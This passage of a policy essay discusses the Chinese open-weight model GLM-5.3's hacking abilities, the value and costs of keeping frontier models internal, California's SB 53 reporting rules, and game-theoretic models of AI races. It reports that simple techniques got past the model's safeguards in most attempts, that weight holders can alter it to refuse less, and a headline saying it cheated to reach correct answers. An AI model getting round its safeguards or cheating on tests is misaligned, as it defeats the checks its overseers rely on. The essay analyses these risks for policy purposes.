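Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Zhipu would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. On 17 September CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published an assessment that found GLM-5.3 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model to date. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic say that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

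Their tests support this on one benchmark. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports the results on ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. This difference is too small to show which model is better. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of 4 of 100 programs, while its predecessor GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 took control of none. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two publicly known flaws into an attack in eight hours, at a cost of $20.40 and with 20 minutes of human attention.

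Other testers are more reserved. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model. Irregular also asked the model to find flaws it had planted in open-source code. Code that GLM-5.3 remembered from training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, so its results may overstate how well it would find flaws in unfamiliar code. Closed models also draw on remembered code. Barry measured a lag of six to seven months, which is also somewhat longer than Anthropic's comparison suggests.

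There is little sign that limiting access to Mythos Preview delayed GLM-5.3 much. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2's cyber skills as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a model anyone could buy, which had come out 131 days earlier. GLM-5.3's weights were due after a similar interval, about 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use. That interval is 185 days if counted from the day Anthropic's staff began using the model. However, Mythos Preview was a bigger step forward than Opus 4.6, so followers might have copied it sooner or more completely if they had been able to buy it.

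Zhipu's notes on the model, *GLM-5.3*, help explain the speed. The company says it used the same base model as for GLM-5.2, got every improvement from post-training, and saw cyber skills develop faster than it expected. Anthropic says Zhipu drew those skills from leading American models. Both accounts could be true, because a developer would use another model's outputs during post-training. But if cyber skills come largely with better programming, a leading developer that wanted to slow their spread would also have to withhold its general coding models, which earn much of its money.

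The months before GLM-5.3 arrived were still useful because defenders had Mythos Preview and attackers didn't. AI Frontiers calls such a period an "adaptation buffer". Strict internal-only use would waste most of it, because defenders outside the company would have no model to search their software for vulnerabilities and might not know they needed to hurry.

Any time gained by keeping a model internal runs out once a follower publishes the weights of a comparable one. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts, and people who have the weights can also alter the model so that it refuses less. Defenders can use the model too, and those without access to Mythos Preview probably gained the most from the release of GLM-5.3. Even if the leader keeps its model internal, a dangerous skill stays scarce only until the least cautious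 company able to reproduce it publishes its weights.

### What outsiders would know

Independent researchers can find out what a model does once its developer releases it, but if the developer uses it only internally, the public depends on what the company chooses to publish. One participant in Field and colleagues' study called internal-only use "a big risk factor, because there's just less information". Buck and Anders worry that the public might learn of a new capability only after the company had made irreversible decisions.

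A developer can publish test results without releasing the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The results are valuable, but outsiders cannot check the tests or run different ones. Rivals also learn from the results what is possible, so a company that withholds a model to protect its lead has a reason to publish nothing.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses part of this problem. It requires some developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This requirement covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion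 in damage.

The remedy is only partial. The developer makes its own assessment, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law, so officials get information that the public doesn't. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, but not for a model they keep internal. The summaries are three months apart, so the 42 days that Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview before its announcement could have fallen entirely between two of them.

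AI Frontiers would go further and require developers to tell the US government about their most capable internal systems and how they use and protect them. It also proposes that CAISI, which tests models before release under voluntary agreements, begin testing earlier in development. Almost all of Field and colleagues' participants favoured some form of transparency, but they disagreed about "red lines", fixed limits that would trigger a strong response. One objected that the more precisely a rule defines a limit, the less it relates to the danger it is meant to prevent. A reporting requirement avoids this problem because officials can decide what matters after seeing the information.

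Every report also creates a risk of leaks. If officials or outside testers passed on what they saw, p would rise and the leader would lose some of its advantage. Confidential reports to a small office carry less of this risk than public ones, but they give the public less information.

### Whether knowing a rival's position makes a race safer

Openness about capabilities could have another drawback if developers are racing and take less care under pressure. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) studied this in *Racing to the Precipice*, using a mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI.

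Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus precaution, and the highest score wins. The winner's precaution level is the probability that its AI is safe, and if it isn't, everyone gets nothing. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus a number called enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as an unsafe AI.

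If all capabilities are public, the best team needs to stop only the runner-up from overtaking. The runner-up can win by cutting its precautions to below the leader's by more than the lead, which is worth the extra danger only if it dislikes losing enough. The leader can therefore afford

precaution = lead ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's precaution is 0.4, leaving a 60 per cent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.5, it can be completely safe. Close races are the dangerous ones.

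Knowledge of capabilities matters because teams can use it to see when a race is close. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and their capabilities can differ by up to four times what a team gains by dropping every precaution. The equations then give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The risk is about 8 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and about 23 per cent if both teams know both. Armstrong and his co-authors conclude that more information makes the race more dangerous, and that more teams and more enmity can too.

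That conclusion depends on the numbers. Suppose skill matters much less, with capabilities differing by at most half of what a team gains by dropping every precaution, and enmity is also 0.5. With two teams, the risk is then 50 per cent if neither knows any capabilities, 78 per cent if each knows only its own, and 67 per cent if each knows both. Complete ignorance is still the safest, but it isn't realistic for AI developers, since they test their own models. Two teams that each know their own capability are now safer if they also know each other's.

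Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager reach a more mixed result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Their model keeps the shared disaster and the trade-off between safety and speed, but a better performance raises the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less and take more care, while those who learn that they are close cut their precautions. Which effect is larger depends partly on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of victory.

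Both models assume that the race ends with one winner and that taking more care slows a developer down. AI development has had no such end point so far, and some safety work improves the product. The models fit best if the feedback loop is strong enough to make a small lead permanent.

Internal-only use would change both the size of the gap and what each side knows about it. In the gap model, if the leader holds its models back for six months, the follower is 7.6 months behind the leader's internal models but only 1.6 months behind its public ones. A follower that judged by the public models would think the race was close and might cut its precautions to win. The leader would know the true gap only if it could tell how good the follower's unreleased models were.
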